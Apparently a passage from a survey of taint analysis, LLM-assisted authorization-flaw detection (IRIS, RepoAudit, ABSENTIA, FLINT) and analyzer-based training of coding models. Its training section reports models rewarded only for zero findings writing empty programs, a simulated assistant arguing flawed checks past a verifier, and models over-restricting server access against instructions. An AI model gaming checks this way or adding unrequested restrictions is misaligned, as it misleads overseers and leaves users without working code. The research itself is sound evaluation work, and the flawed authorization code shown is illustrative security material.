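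Facebook also used Pysa to check proposed changes to Instagram's code, and it gave results in about an hour. In the first half of 2020 it reported 330 distinct issues in proposed changes, of which 49 were significant, 131 were real but less severe because of other circumstances, and 150 were false alarms. It accounted for 44% of the security issues that Facebook's engineers found in the Instagram server code in that period. That is a good record for an automatic check, but the figures cover many types of flaw and don't show how well Pysa finds leaks of personal data. Facebook's security engineers also kept adjusting the rules, which a small company may not have the staff to do.

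### Adding a language model

Writing the lists of sources and sinks takes a lot of work. CodeQL has handwritten lists for more than 360 Java library modules but still missed a serious flaw in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. The library put text from the user into an error message and passed the message to a function that could run it as code. CodeQL's lists didn't include that function as a sink.

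Li, Dutta and Naik's system, IRIS, uses a language model to write the lists of sources and sinks. CodeQL first extracts the functions that a project calls or makes available. The model labels those that could be sources or sinks for a given type of vulnerability, and CodeQL searches for paths between them. Finally, the model reads the code around each path and discards the paths it classifies as harmless. For cron-utils, CodeQL found eight paths with the new lists, and the model correctly discarded five, leaving three alerts that included the real flaw.

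IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, while CodeQL alone found 27. On average, 85% of IRIS's alerts in a project were false, compared with 90% of CodeQL's. IRIS found more vulnerabilities mainly because it had better lists of sources and sinks. A model could presumably also label which fields are personal and which calls send data to outside companies, but Li and colleagues tested IRIS on vulnerabilities such as code injection, not on privacy leaks.

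Other systems have the model trace the data itself. In *RepoAudit*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five functions involved in a known bug, where a program uses a pointer that may be empty. The model wrongly reported that almost every pointer in the code could be empty. RepoAudit therefore gives it one function at a time. It finds the starting points, asks the model where the data goes within each function, records the answers, and moves on to other functions only when data crosses into them. It then checks separately whether the steps in the path can happen in that order and whether the conditions along it can all be true at once.

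RepoAudit found 40 real bugs in 15 projects, and 78% of its reports were correct. It took about 26 minutes and cost $2.54 per project. All of these were memory bugs, so the precision may not be the same for data leaks. RepoAudit is practical for a coding assistant because it can analyze code that doesn't build, which is often the case in the middle of an edit. For some languages, CodeQL has to build the project first.

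Some newer hybrids have the model work on the query as well as the lists. *ARQ* (2026) describes QLCoder, which writes complete CodeQL queries from public vulnerability records. ARQ itself improves existing queries by testing them on small programs. It also runs those programs to confirm which ones have the flaw.

### Results on the OWASP Benchmark

Duarte and colleagues compared several of these tools on injection flaws using the OWASP Benchmark, a pair of artificial applications in Java and Python whose builders labeled each test case as vulnerable or safe. The Java application had 1,572 injection cases, 819 of them vulnerable, and the Python application had 677, 240 of them vulnerable. A tool's true-positive rate is the share of vulnerable cases it reports, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe cases it wrongly reports. Youden's $J$ is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive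 rate, and it is zero for a tool that guesses. All rates and scores are averages over types of injection.

| Tool, on Java | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| IRIS | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| RepoAudit | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

CodeQL caught nearly all the vulnerabilities but also flagged about half of the safe cases. The language model in IRIS removed most of those false alarms but lost about a third of the vulnerabilities. RepoAudit rarely flagged safe code but missed more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities. The best choice depends on whether missed vulnerabilities or false alarms do more damage.

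The false-positive rate here can't be compared with the 85% from the IRIS paper. The 85% is the share of alerts that are false, and it was high partly because real projects contain far more safe code than vulnerable code. In the Java benchmark, about half of the cases are vulnerable.

In Python, CodeQL's $J$ fell by 0.31, to about 0.18, and IRIS's fell to 0.24. Duarte and colleagues suggest that the existing rules suit Java better. Their own tool, ABSENTIA, uses a model to read the code behind each endpoint. It scored 0.43 in Python and 0.37 in Java, so the Python cases don't seem to be harder in general.

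These comparisons probably underrate the hybrids. IRIS, RepoAudit and ABSENTIA all used MiniMax-2.5, a fairly cheap model that anyone can download. When the researchers ran ABSENTIA on the Python cases with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, its false-positive rate fell from 0.42 to 0.14 and its true-positive rate rose from 0.85 to 0.95, at about six times the cost. They didn't repeat the test for IRIS or RepoAudit. They had to write their own Python version of IRIS, since the original covers only Java. Every case concerns injection, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well any of these tools would find a new flow from an email field to a log.

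### Who may receive the data

Taint analysis has a more basic limit, which better lists and stronger models don't remove. In the endpoint that shows an invoice, invoices are the source and the response is the sink. Data flows from the invoice to the caller whether the owner filter is in place or an assistant has deleted it. Comparing the runs from before and after the deletion therefore shows no difference, although every customer can now read every invoice.

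In a similar example from Facebook's article, a function checks that the caller is an administrator and then deletes a user. Pysa can follow the deleted user's ID from the request to the deletion, but the ID never passes through the check, so the tool can't confirm that the check happened. Taint rules alone are therefore a poor way to find authorization flaws.

Developers can sometimes write the code so that the data passes through the check. In the billing application, a function `require_owner(invoice, current_user)` could return the invoice only to its owner, and the team could list that function as a sanitizer. If an assistant then deleted the call, the comparison would report a new path from invoices to the response. But the tool clears the mark whenever an invoice passes through the function, even if an edit has made the function compare the wrong account numbers. It would also report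 an endpoint that correctly shows an invoice to the customer's accountant without calling `require_owner`. In both cases the analysis can establish that the invoice reaches the caller, but not whether the caller is entitled to it.

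## Finding missing and wrong authorization checks

To find an authorization flaw, a tool has to infer the application's rule for who may access a record, then determine whether the code enforces it. The second step is hard too, because showing that a check is missing requires examining the whole program.

The flawed invoice endpoint looks up an invoice by its number alone. Duarte and colleagues point out that such a lookup is a flaw only if nothing else in the application already limits callers to their own invoices. The check could be in the function that loads invoices, in a class the endpoint inherits from, in a file that lists the application's addresses, or in another service that handles each request first. A tool can report that the check is missing only after it has ruled out all of these places.

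Coding agents without special guidance used to be bad at finding missing and wrong authorization checks. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could find flaws like the invoice example in real open-source applications. The agents found 15 real flaws and raised 93 false alarms. Claude Code was right in 11 of the 16 reports where the application had no check at all, but wrong in all 37 where the checks were spread over several files or ran automatically. In a typical false alarm, the function that returned a project had no permission check of its own but called another function that checked permissions.

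Older tools tried to infer authorization rules with static analysis alone. Liu and colleagues describe several, including AutoISES, which inferred security rules from code and reported violations, and MACE, which checked that an application protected its database operations consistently. Newer tools, including ABSENTIA and FLINT, both from 2026, use a language model to infer the rules, each in a different way.

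### ABSENTIA: one endpoint at a time

Duarte and colleagues' tool, ABSENTIA, first maps the application. An agent identifies the programming framework, the database and the login system, and works out whether the application decides who may see which records by ownership, by role or by both. Two more agents then read the code separately and write search patterns for the ways this application declares endpoints, reads requests, queries the database and identifies the caller. ABSENTIA runs both agents' patterns and links the matches to record which code each endpoint runs and which checks protect it.

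Next, a new agent examines each endpoint. It reads the code, follows calls into other files, and lists what the endpoint must guarantee. For each guarantee, it looks for the code that enforces it and tries to describe a request that the endpoint would accept but the guarantee forbids. If it can describe one, it files a report with set fields. For the flawed invoice endpoint, the report might look like this:

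| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Only the account that owns an invoice can read it |
| Code that should enforce it | The database query in `show_invoice`, which filters by number alone |
| Request that breaks it | A customer logs in and asks for invoice 1042, which belongs to another account |
| Conditions | The attacker has any customer login and can guess an invoice number |
| Effect | The response contains the other customer's invoice |

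Duarte and colleagues call this step invariant falsification. An agent that merely finds some code suspicious can't fill in the third row.

A last stage looks for pairs of endpoints that are harmful only in combination. For example, one endpoint might let users choose the name of an uploaded file, while another serves those files without checking what they are.

### Results on the detection BAC-BENCH

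The researchers tested ABSENTIA on their own detection benchmark, BAC-BENCH, which contains 30 published access flaws from 25 open-source applications in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. Each flaw comes with the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code. The median application has 220 endpoints and 151,000 lines of backend code. ABSENTIA ran on MiniMax-2.5, whose model family has a stated knowledge cutoff of June 2025. All the flaws became public in July 2025 or later, so they were probably not in the model's training data.

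ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, and for 17 of those it correctly did not report the flaw in the fixed version. The static analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep produced 6,398 reports about other things. An agent that used the same model as ABSENTIA and simply searched each application for flaws found three. It could take 200 steps per application but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished.

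The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time to learn which part mattered. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and judged a sample of the reports.

| Method | Flaws found | Reports per application | Confirmed by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per endpoint | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per endpoint, with invariant falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

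Nearly all the flaws found came from sending an agent to every endpoint. Invariant falsification cut the number of reports by a third without losing known flaws, but it may not have made the remaining reports more accurate. A security researcher who reviewed a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 42% of the reports made with falsification and 43% of those made without it.

ABSENTIA missed three flaws because the affected endpoints were not on the map. In the other eight misses, an agent read the right endpoint but didn't report the flaw. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the same 27 mapped endpoints, it reported 22 flaws instead of 19, a difference small enough to be chance. It also failed to find the three unmapped endpoints when given those cases.

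A comparison by Semgrep (2026) also suggests that a strong model alone isn't enough. Semgrep's newer product uses data-flow rules to select code and a model to judge it. On 275 labeled cases from real applications, it found 59.9% of the flaws, while Anthropic's Claude Security, running the much stronger Mythos model, found 13.9%. However, 80.1% of Claude Security's reports were correct, compared with 57.5% of Semgrep's. Semgrep was testing its own product, so the size of the gap deserves some skepticism.

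ABSENTIA examines every endpoint, which cost a median of $44 per application and up to $316, or about $0.20 per endpoint. After a commit (a saved change to the code), it keeps its old verdict for any endpoint whose files didn't change. In the median case it could reuse 37% of its verdicts. It could reuse at least 70% in nine of the 30 cases, but none in eight, because the commit had changed a file that most endpoints depend on.

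The test of reuse is also a rough test of how well ABSENTIA catches bad edits. The researchers analyzed each fixed version before the vulnerable one, so each "commit" removed a security fix. ABSENTIA reported the flaw in 21 of the 30 vulnerable versions.

### A check that restricts nothing

An application can have a check in the right place that stops nobody. Yang and colleagues found one in a business-intelligence platform, in the code for deleting personal access tokens, which are credentials that let scripts and other programs use the platform on a person's behalf. Here is the logic, shortened and translated into Python:

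```python
def delete_token(caller, token_id):
    described = {"id": token_id, "owner": caller.id,
                 "company": caller.company_id}
    if cannot(caller, "delete", "token", described):
        raise Forbidden()
    database.delete("tokens", id=token_id)
```

Suppose Ada asks to delete token 88, which belongs to Ben. The code builds a description of the token that lists Ada as its owner, because it copies the owner from the caller's login instead of looking up who owns the token. It then checks whether Ada may delete a token that belongs to her. The check passes, so the last line deletes Ben's token.

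Yang and colleagues confirmed this on their own copy of the platform, using two accounts with the lowest default role. The first user deleted the second user's token, which stopped working immediately. When the first user tried to renew the second user's token, the platform returned "not found", because that endpoint loads the token with a query limited to the caller's own tokens.

The check looks convincing because it uses the right permission library, names the right action and type of record, and ends the request if permission is denied. Yang and colleagues showed the code to a DeepSeek model and asked for authorization flaws, but it reported none. It cited this check when they asked whether anything restricted the deletion.

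Semgrep describes a similar mistake in Indico, a conference management application. The code overwrote the variable holding the caller's record with the requested user's record, then checked whether that user could modify their own account, so the check always passed. Claude Code found this one, perhaps because the whole mistake was inside a single function.

### FLINT: making the code prove the check

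Yang and colleagues' tool, FLINT, handles false checks by dividing the work between a model and a verifier, a conventional program that analyzes the code. For each endpoint, the model lists every place where the code reads or changes a record that the caller selected, and every check that appears to restrict that access. The verifier accepts the list of accesses without testing it, because an extra access can only cause a false alarm. It accepts a check only if the code shows that the check meets Yang and colleagues' definition, which requires it to act for the caller, concern the record in question, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation.

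To test the first two conditions, the verifier traces each value in the check to the caller's login, the request, a stored record or a constant. Unlike taint analysis, which determines whether marked data could reach a certain point, this method identifies whose data it is. In the token example, the owner and company come from the caller's login, and the token's number comes from the request. The verifier rejects the check because no value comes from the stored token.

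The verifier must also make sure that nobody can get around a valid check. It gives each check a level: 1 if it establishes that the caller may read the record, 2 if the caller may change it, and 3 for full control. In simplified form, the authority that the caller has proved before an access $a$ is

$$\text{authority}(a) = \min_{\text{paths to } a} \;\; \max_{\text{valid checks on the path}} \text{level}$$

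with 0 for a path that has no valid check. Reading a record requires level 1, and creating, changing or deleting one requires level 2. Suppose the billing application allows a request if the caller owns the invoice or if the request contains `force=true`. The first path has level 3 and the second has level 0. The minimum is 0, so FLINT reports the endpoint.

Before reporting an access, FLINT gives the model the reason and lets it list other checks. In the token example, the model listed no check at first, then listed the false one, which the verifier rejected. FLINT also compares an endpoint with others that handle the same type of record. In Mattermost, a team messaging application, the endpoints for editing and deleting a comment checked who owned it, but the one for restoring a deleted comment didn't.

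Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 57 popular open-source applications and found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of them. They confirmed each one with a working attack between two low-privilege accounts. Only 40 of the 112 endpoints had no check, so a tool that only looks for missing checks would miss most of these vulnerabilities. The most common mistake, with 41 cases, was a check on the wrong record, for example one that confirms access to a project and then returns a document from a different project. In 12 cases the request could specify which user to check, and in nine the code continued after the check failed.

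### Telling vulnerable code from fixed code

The researchers also tested FLINT on 69 endpoints from 35 projects, each before and after a public security fix. They compared it with three other approaches. In one, a direct audit, the model received the same code excerpt as FLINT and simply listed the flaws it found. The other two used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI as harnesses, the software that lets a model search and read files. All four ran on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so the results don't show how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models would do.

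| Approach | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct audit | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Code harness | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI harness | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

These figures are averages over projects. An approach told a pair apart if it flagged the vulnerable version and not the fixed one. FLINT easily beat the direct audit, but both harnesses did better than FLINT. FLINT's main weakness was with fixed code. It kept reporting an endpoint when it couldn't verify the new check, while an agent could read the check and judge it good enough. FLINT cost less than a cent per endpoint, and Claude Code cost four to five times as much.

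FLINT may do somewhat worse on other endpoints, because the researchers improved it while running it on these. Its results also vary between runs. A second run flagged 61 vulnerable versions, the same number as the first, but it flagged 34 fixed versions instead of 21.

The agents' results are surprisingly good, given that the undirected agent in the ABSENTIA study found only three of 30 flaws. The two studies used different models and flaws, but they also set different tasks. Here, the researchers told the agents which endpoint to examine. The undirected ABSENTIA agent had to search a whole application, and when it was assigned one endpoint at a time, it found 18 flaws. A coding assistant that has just edited an endpoint can likewise check that endpoint without searching the whole application.

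FLINT's model may also have done well because it recognized some of the 69 pairs, which come from public fixes in projects that the researchers didn't disguise. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested agents on AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 real flaws in applications whose names and other identifying details they had disguised. When they restored the real names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%, and some agents recalled specific facts about the software. Memory probably doesn't fully explain FLINT's result, though, since the direct audit used the same model and did much worse.

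### The near-miss test

In the most useful experiment for judging edits, Yang and colleagues weakened real security fixes, each with a single change that made the original attack work again. Each result, which they call a near miss, still contains a check that resembles the fix. A coding assistant could easily make the same kind of change while clearing an error or tidying a function.

They used three kinds of weakening. Suppose the billing application lets customers change an invoice's due date:

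```python
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(number)
    if not can(current_user, "edit", invoice):
        abort(404)
    invoice.due_date = request.form["due_date"]
```

Each of these changes would widen access without removing the check:

| Weakening | Line after the change | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker permission | `if not can(current_user, "view", invoice):` | people who may only view the invoice |
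| Wrong person | `if not can(request.form["user"], "edit", invoice):` | anyone who can name somebody with permission |
| Failure ignored | `logger.warning("not allowed")` in place of `abort(404)` | every logged-in customer |

As with a deleted owner filter, a test in which the owner changes the due date could still pass after any of these changes.

The researchers had answers from all four approaches for 31 near misses. The next table shows how many each approach flagged and how often it also flagged the real fix.

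| | Direct audit | FLINT | Claude Code harness | Codex CLI harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker permission (19) | 4 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong person (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Failure ignored (8) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| All near misses (31) | 14 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Real fixes wrongly flagged (31) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Pairs told apart (31) | 10 | 18 | 24 | 23 |

The Codex CLI harness failed to flag only one near miss, but it wrongly flagged seven sound fixes. Claude Code failed to flag four near misses and wrongly flagged three sound fixes, so the two harnesses distinguished almost the same number of pairs. With only 31 cases, chance could explain why FLINT and the agents flagged different numbers of near misses (p = 0.45 for Claude Code and 0.07 for Codex CLI).

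Almost all of the direct audit's failures involved weaker permissions. It caught 10 of the 12 other near misses, and the remaining approaches caught 11 or 12. When code ignores a failed permission check, the flaw is visible in the code itself, since nobody writes a check just to log the result and carry on. But `can(current_user, "view", invoice)` is correct in an endpoint that displays an invoice. To recognize it as a flaw in an endpoint that changes the due date, a reader has to know that the change requires more than permission to view.

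That's common sense in the due-date example, but real permissions are often more fine-grained. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a flaw in Outline, an application for shared documents, where the endpoint for giving a group access to a document required only the `update` permission, which editors have. Anyone who could edit a document could therefore add a group they belonged to and make its members administrators of the document. Requiring `update` sounds reasonable, because adding a group updates the document's settings. The evidence against it was that the endpoint for adding a single user required a stronger permission, `manageUsers`.

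The agents may have done better on weaker permissions because they could search the whole project for this kind of evidence, while the direct audit had only an excerpt. FLINT assesses a permission's strength largely from its name and the model's description of it. It treats a permission called "view" as too weak to authorize a change, but it cleared two near misses because the weaker permission's name didn't suggest reading. It cleared three more because the model had listed no access for the verifier to examine, and it marked the last two as uncertain.

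The test's scoring was also generous, because any finding inside the endpoint counted, even one about a different problem. Yang and colleagues applied a stricter rule to 32 of the new flaws they had found, all in endpoints where a check existed but failed to protect the record. A report counted only if it identified the exposed access. FLINT succeeded in 18 cases, Codex CLI in 15 and Claude Code in 12, again with no significant difference. These cases probably favor FLINT, since its developers found them. The agents' rates, 47% for Codex CLI and 38% for Claude Code, are far below their near-miss scores. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on the security review of pull requests, describes a reviewer that correctly blocked a change but failed to identify the authorization flaw in it. A developer who gets such a warning may fix the wrong thing and merge the change with the flaw still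 in it.

An assistant reviewing its own edit might also argue that a bad check is sound. To simulate this, Yang and colleagues told a model to persuade FLINT's verifier to accept accesses the verifier had objected to, citing any real code that might pass for a check. An early attempt got three of 34 known vulnerabilities past the verifier. The researchers then added a rule against each trick. In 34 attempts with more than 50,000 claims, the final version of the verifier accepted no access they knew was unprotected. But three of the 27 attempts after one round of fixes had still found new gaps, so there are probably others.

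### Where inferring the policy fails

The near-miss results suggest that current tools are good at spotting a broken check once they know what it should do, but are weaker at working that out. In the AnonVul study, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. The researchers classified all 1,353 failed attempts by the six agents, and the most common cause, at 35%, was failing to work out who should be barred from doing what. For example, the code-hosting application Gitea let users with read-only access obtain a project's unpublished releases. GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in Gitea but did not identify that these users should be barred from unpublished releases.

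ABSENTIA depends on a model inferring the access rule from the endpoint's code and the data behind it, which may not contain enough information to determine the rule. Semgrep gives the example of two nearly identical endpoints that look up any user by number. One returns home addresses and passport numbers, while the other returns only usernames and email addresses. The second is safe only if those two fields are meant to be public in that application.

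FLINT avoids some of this guesswork by assuming that every record a caller can select needs a check. The assumption is wrong for public records. In five whole applications, FLINT reported definite findings against 49% of the endpoints. It ranks its findings to make such a list usable, but of the 156 findings the model classified as needing no check, 111 came from a single application that lets anyone read much of its data.

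Comparing similar endpoints, as FLINT did in Mattermost, provides better evidence because it draws on the developers' own decisions. It misses a flaw that every similar endpoint shares, which may well happen where an agent has copied one endpoint to make the others. It can also flag an endpoint that is more open than the rest on purpose.

The database can be another source of evidence about who should see a record. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a program that sits in front of a running application and blocks requests for other people's records. It infers ownership from the links between database tables, such as an invoice's account number. On six applications, three of them built to be insecure, it blocked every attack in the main tests and less than 0.7% of legitimate requests. If an assistant deletes the owner filter from the code, those links remain in the database as evidence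 of ownership. But ownership is only part of most policies. A customer's accountant may need to see an invoice without owning it, and the database may not record that a payroll clerk should see salaries and a receptionist shouldn't.

Evidence of an authorization check is sometimes outside the code. In *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) built NEO, a tool for applications made of many small services in different languages. It found 17 of 20 known flaws, and 81% of its reports on those applications were correct. Across all the applications they tested, four of NEO's 12 false alarms concerned operations that did have a check, such as one in an outside service or a configuration file that NEO couldn't access.

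A coding assistant can judge an edit against the code as it was before, which none of these experiments did. ABSENTIA reuses old verdicts for unchanged endpoints but examines a changed endpoint afresh, and the near-miss test judged each version separately. An assistant could run FLINT's verifier on both versions and look for accesses where the proved authority fell. Deleting the owner filter from the invoice endpoint would lower it from 3 to 0, and changing "edit" to "view" would lower it from 2 to 1. Like a comparison of two policies, this would also flag a sharing feature that the developer had asked for if the verifier couldn't confirm the new rule for accountants. It would miss a new endpoint written without a check, because there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

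## Training models with feedback from program analysis

A coding assistant can run an analyzer on an edit it has written. The company that trains the assistant can also run one during training, so that the model learns to write code with fewer flaws. This works only for flaws the analyzer can detect, and it usually can't detect a missing owner filter.

### How findings change a model

The simplest way to use a program analyzer in training is to remove every example program it flags and train the model to imitate the rest. A related method from 2024, HexaCoder, uses the analyzer CodeQL to help generate secure examples. According to Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, HexaCoder's developers acknowledge that some of this code may be labeled "secure" even though it no longer does its original job.

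An analyzer can also rank pairs of answers. If two programs do the same task and the analyzer flags only one, training can make the unflagged program more likely relative to the other. ProSec, also from 2024, trains on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. The score, or reward, is typically the share of tests passed minus a penalty for findings:

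$$r = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}} - \lambda \times \text{number of findings}$$

Suppose the task is to look up a customer's invoices by month, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In one training step, the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Tests passed | Findings | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right query, with the user's text pasted into the command | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
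| Right query, with the user's text passed separately | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Safe query that mishandles some months | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty function | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average reward is 0.5. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer with that average. It adjusts the weights so that the second answer becomes more likely and the empty function less likely, then moves on to the next task. (It also divides the differences by their standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs.)

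$\lambda$ sets how much a finding lowers the reward relative to failed tests. Here, one injection flaw lowers it as much as failing half the tests. If the reward counted only findings, the empty function would score the same as the best answer.

### Rewards from an analyzer

That is what happened to Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. When they rewarded a model only for having no findings, it learned to write empty programs and comments. Their system, REAL, therefore uses a weighted average of two scores:

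$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

The quality score is 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise, so one finding lowers it as much as five. The function score is the share of tests passed. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

REAL's analyzer works much like taint analysis and covers 18 types of flaw. Yao and colleagues built it after finding CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on their tasks. They designed it to catch as many flaws as possible rather than to avoid false alarms. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, on 655 general security tasks and, separately, on 339 tasks that involve writing database queries.

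On new security tasks, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that worked and had no findings rose from 11% to 62%. Training the same model to imitate correct, secure solutions raised the share only to 46%. On the database tasks, the share rose from 59% to 86%. In one example, a smaller model at first pasted the user's text into the query and also got the logic wrong. It learned to pass the text separately before it learned to write the right query.

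Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for passing tests. On the database tasks, the share of working programs rose from 65% to 87%, but the share with no findings fell from 88% to 6%. This reward did nothing to preserve the safeguards, since the tests usually pass without them. Training with only this reward could also lead a model to drop owner filters, although nobody seems to have measured this.

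The same analyzer gave the reward and scored the final programs, so in these results a model that had learned to evade it would look just like one that had learned to write secure code. This problem also affects the finding that the model trained on the analyzer's reward did much better than one trained with security tests as the reward (62% against 32% on the general tasks), because the analyzer scored both models.

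*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a similar reward with Bandit, a free scanner for Python. The coding problems came from programming contests, where a program reads numbers or text and prints an answer. These programs have no users, accounts or access rights, so even a perfect analyzer would find no access flaws in them.

The trial was small, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 20 test problems. The best version passed at least one test on one of the 20. Bandit flagged nothing in any program, so every program got the same maximum security score. Three of the four versions had an average reward of 0.40, which is what a program gets if it fails completely but triggers no alert. The trial mainly tested a different idea, giving partial credit for programs that run or print something, and it provides no evidence about security.

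### Learned scorers and real attacks

CodeQL is a more capable analyzer than Bandit, but no 2026 model appears to have been trained with CodeQL's findings as its reward. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give some reasons in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. CodeQL is slow, and each training step produces thousands of programs. Many analyzers also need code that compiles, whereas training tasks often ask for a single function. No analyzer covers every language and type of flaw.

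SecCoderX uses a second language model as the scorer, trained on known vulnerable code and told which type of flaw to look for. On four sets of labeled code, the scorer caught 81% of the flaws on average, and 59% of its reports were correct.

SecCoderX runs no tests during training. To discourage empty programs, it compares each program with what the model wrote before training and deducts points if the new one is less than half as long. It also adds points for keeping a similar structure. Wu, Du and colleagues trained on 24,000 coding requests designed to elicit flawed code.

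| Method, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL, general security tasks | 30% → 76% | 39% → 83% | 11% → 62% |
| REAL, database tasks | 65% → 86% | 88% → 100% | 59% → 86% |
| SecCoderX, average of two benchmarks | 57% → 56% | 48% → 54% | 32% → 36% |

SecCoderX reports much smaller gains than REAL, but it measured them on outside benchmarks, while REAL trained and tested on the same kinds of task and scored the results with its own analyzer. Two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, reduced the same model's combined score from 32% to about 20%, because much of the code it wrote no longer worked.

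Rewards can also target parts of a program. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), a teacher model identifies the parts of C or C++ code that implement a safeguard, such as a call to a safe function. The model being trained is rewarded for those parts and penalized if the program still has a flaw.

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest comparison of rewards so far in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. In their system, FALCON, a language model writes scripts that attack new code by calling it with hostile input, but the model does not predict what should happen. FALCON runs the scripts in isolation and records the results, and 21 fixed detectors search the record for signs that an attack worked. FALCON discards scripts that produce false evidence, for example by performing the dangerous operation themselves.

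During training, FALCON lowers the security score only if the program crashes or a detector finds evidence of a successful attack. Uncertain cases count as secure. Le and colleagues chose this rule because repeatedly punishing correct code would push the model toward overly defensive programs that do less of what the user wanted.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO. Half of the reward came from functionality tests and half from one or two security scorers. One of the scorers, SecCodePRM, is a trained model like the one in SecCoderX. The table gives the share of programs that passed both functionality and security checks that were not used in training.

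| Source of the security reward | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

When the smaller model was trained with REAL's analyzer or with SecCodePRM, its held-out score eventually fell. All six rewards kept rising during training, so the reward alone would have made every version look successful. Combining those two scorers didn't help, but adding real attacks to either one did. An analyzer therefore seems useful as part of a reward when something else checks what the program does.

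### Guidance without changing the weights

Training requires access to a model's weights, which most companies that use coding assistants don't have. They can still feed an analyzer's findings to the model while it works.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep after every line a model wrote. In one version of their method, called Steering, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it when Semgrep raises an alert. It then adds the alert and a suggested fix to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

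Steering worked best for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks chosen because analyzers flag typical solutions to them. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The model also generated 1.7 times as much text. Having the model repeatedly criticize its own code, without an analyzer, did almost as well (63.5%) but generated 18 times as much text. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly with Steering because they often broke the program when a fix required reorganizing it.

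Steering worsened results on tasks from BaxBench. These tasks require a server that accepts connections from any address, so that the tests can reach it, but a Semgrep rule flags this setting. The models over-restricted access by changing the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task's requirements first. The share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

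In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. They first found ordinary coding requests that led a model to write code that Semgrep flagged, then had a language model write many variations of them. An optimizer ran the model on these requests and gave Semgrep's findings to another model, which rewrote the system prompt. The optimizer kept the versions that led to the fewest findings.

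The final prompts reduced the rate of flawed programs by up to 48% on new requests, with little change in the share of programs that passed their tests. They also helped on 203 tasks taken from developers' real sessions with coding agents. Finding a prompt cost about $150 per model on average. A team can read and edit the prompt, unlike a change to the weights.

A plain request for security did less. Even when the researchers asked for secure code and listed the types of weakness to avoid, models wrote code with findings 23% of the time. (The test requests came from a process that looked for trouble, so the rate for everyday work is probably lower.)

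Semgrep both guided the search for a prompt and scored the result, the same problem as in REAL. Lunghi and colleagues measured how much this can matter by comparing four ways of using an analyzer across three models on RiskyPy. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but when an independent judge assessed security, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only two. The judge was a language model that agreed only moderately well with two human experts, about as well as they agreed with each other.

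### Ways to satisfy an analyzer

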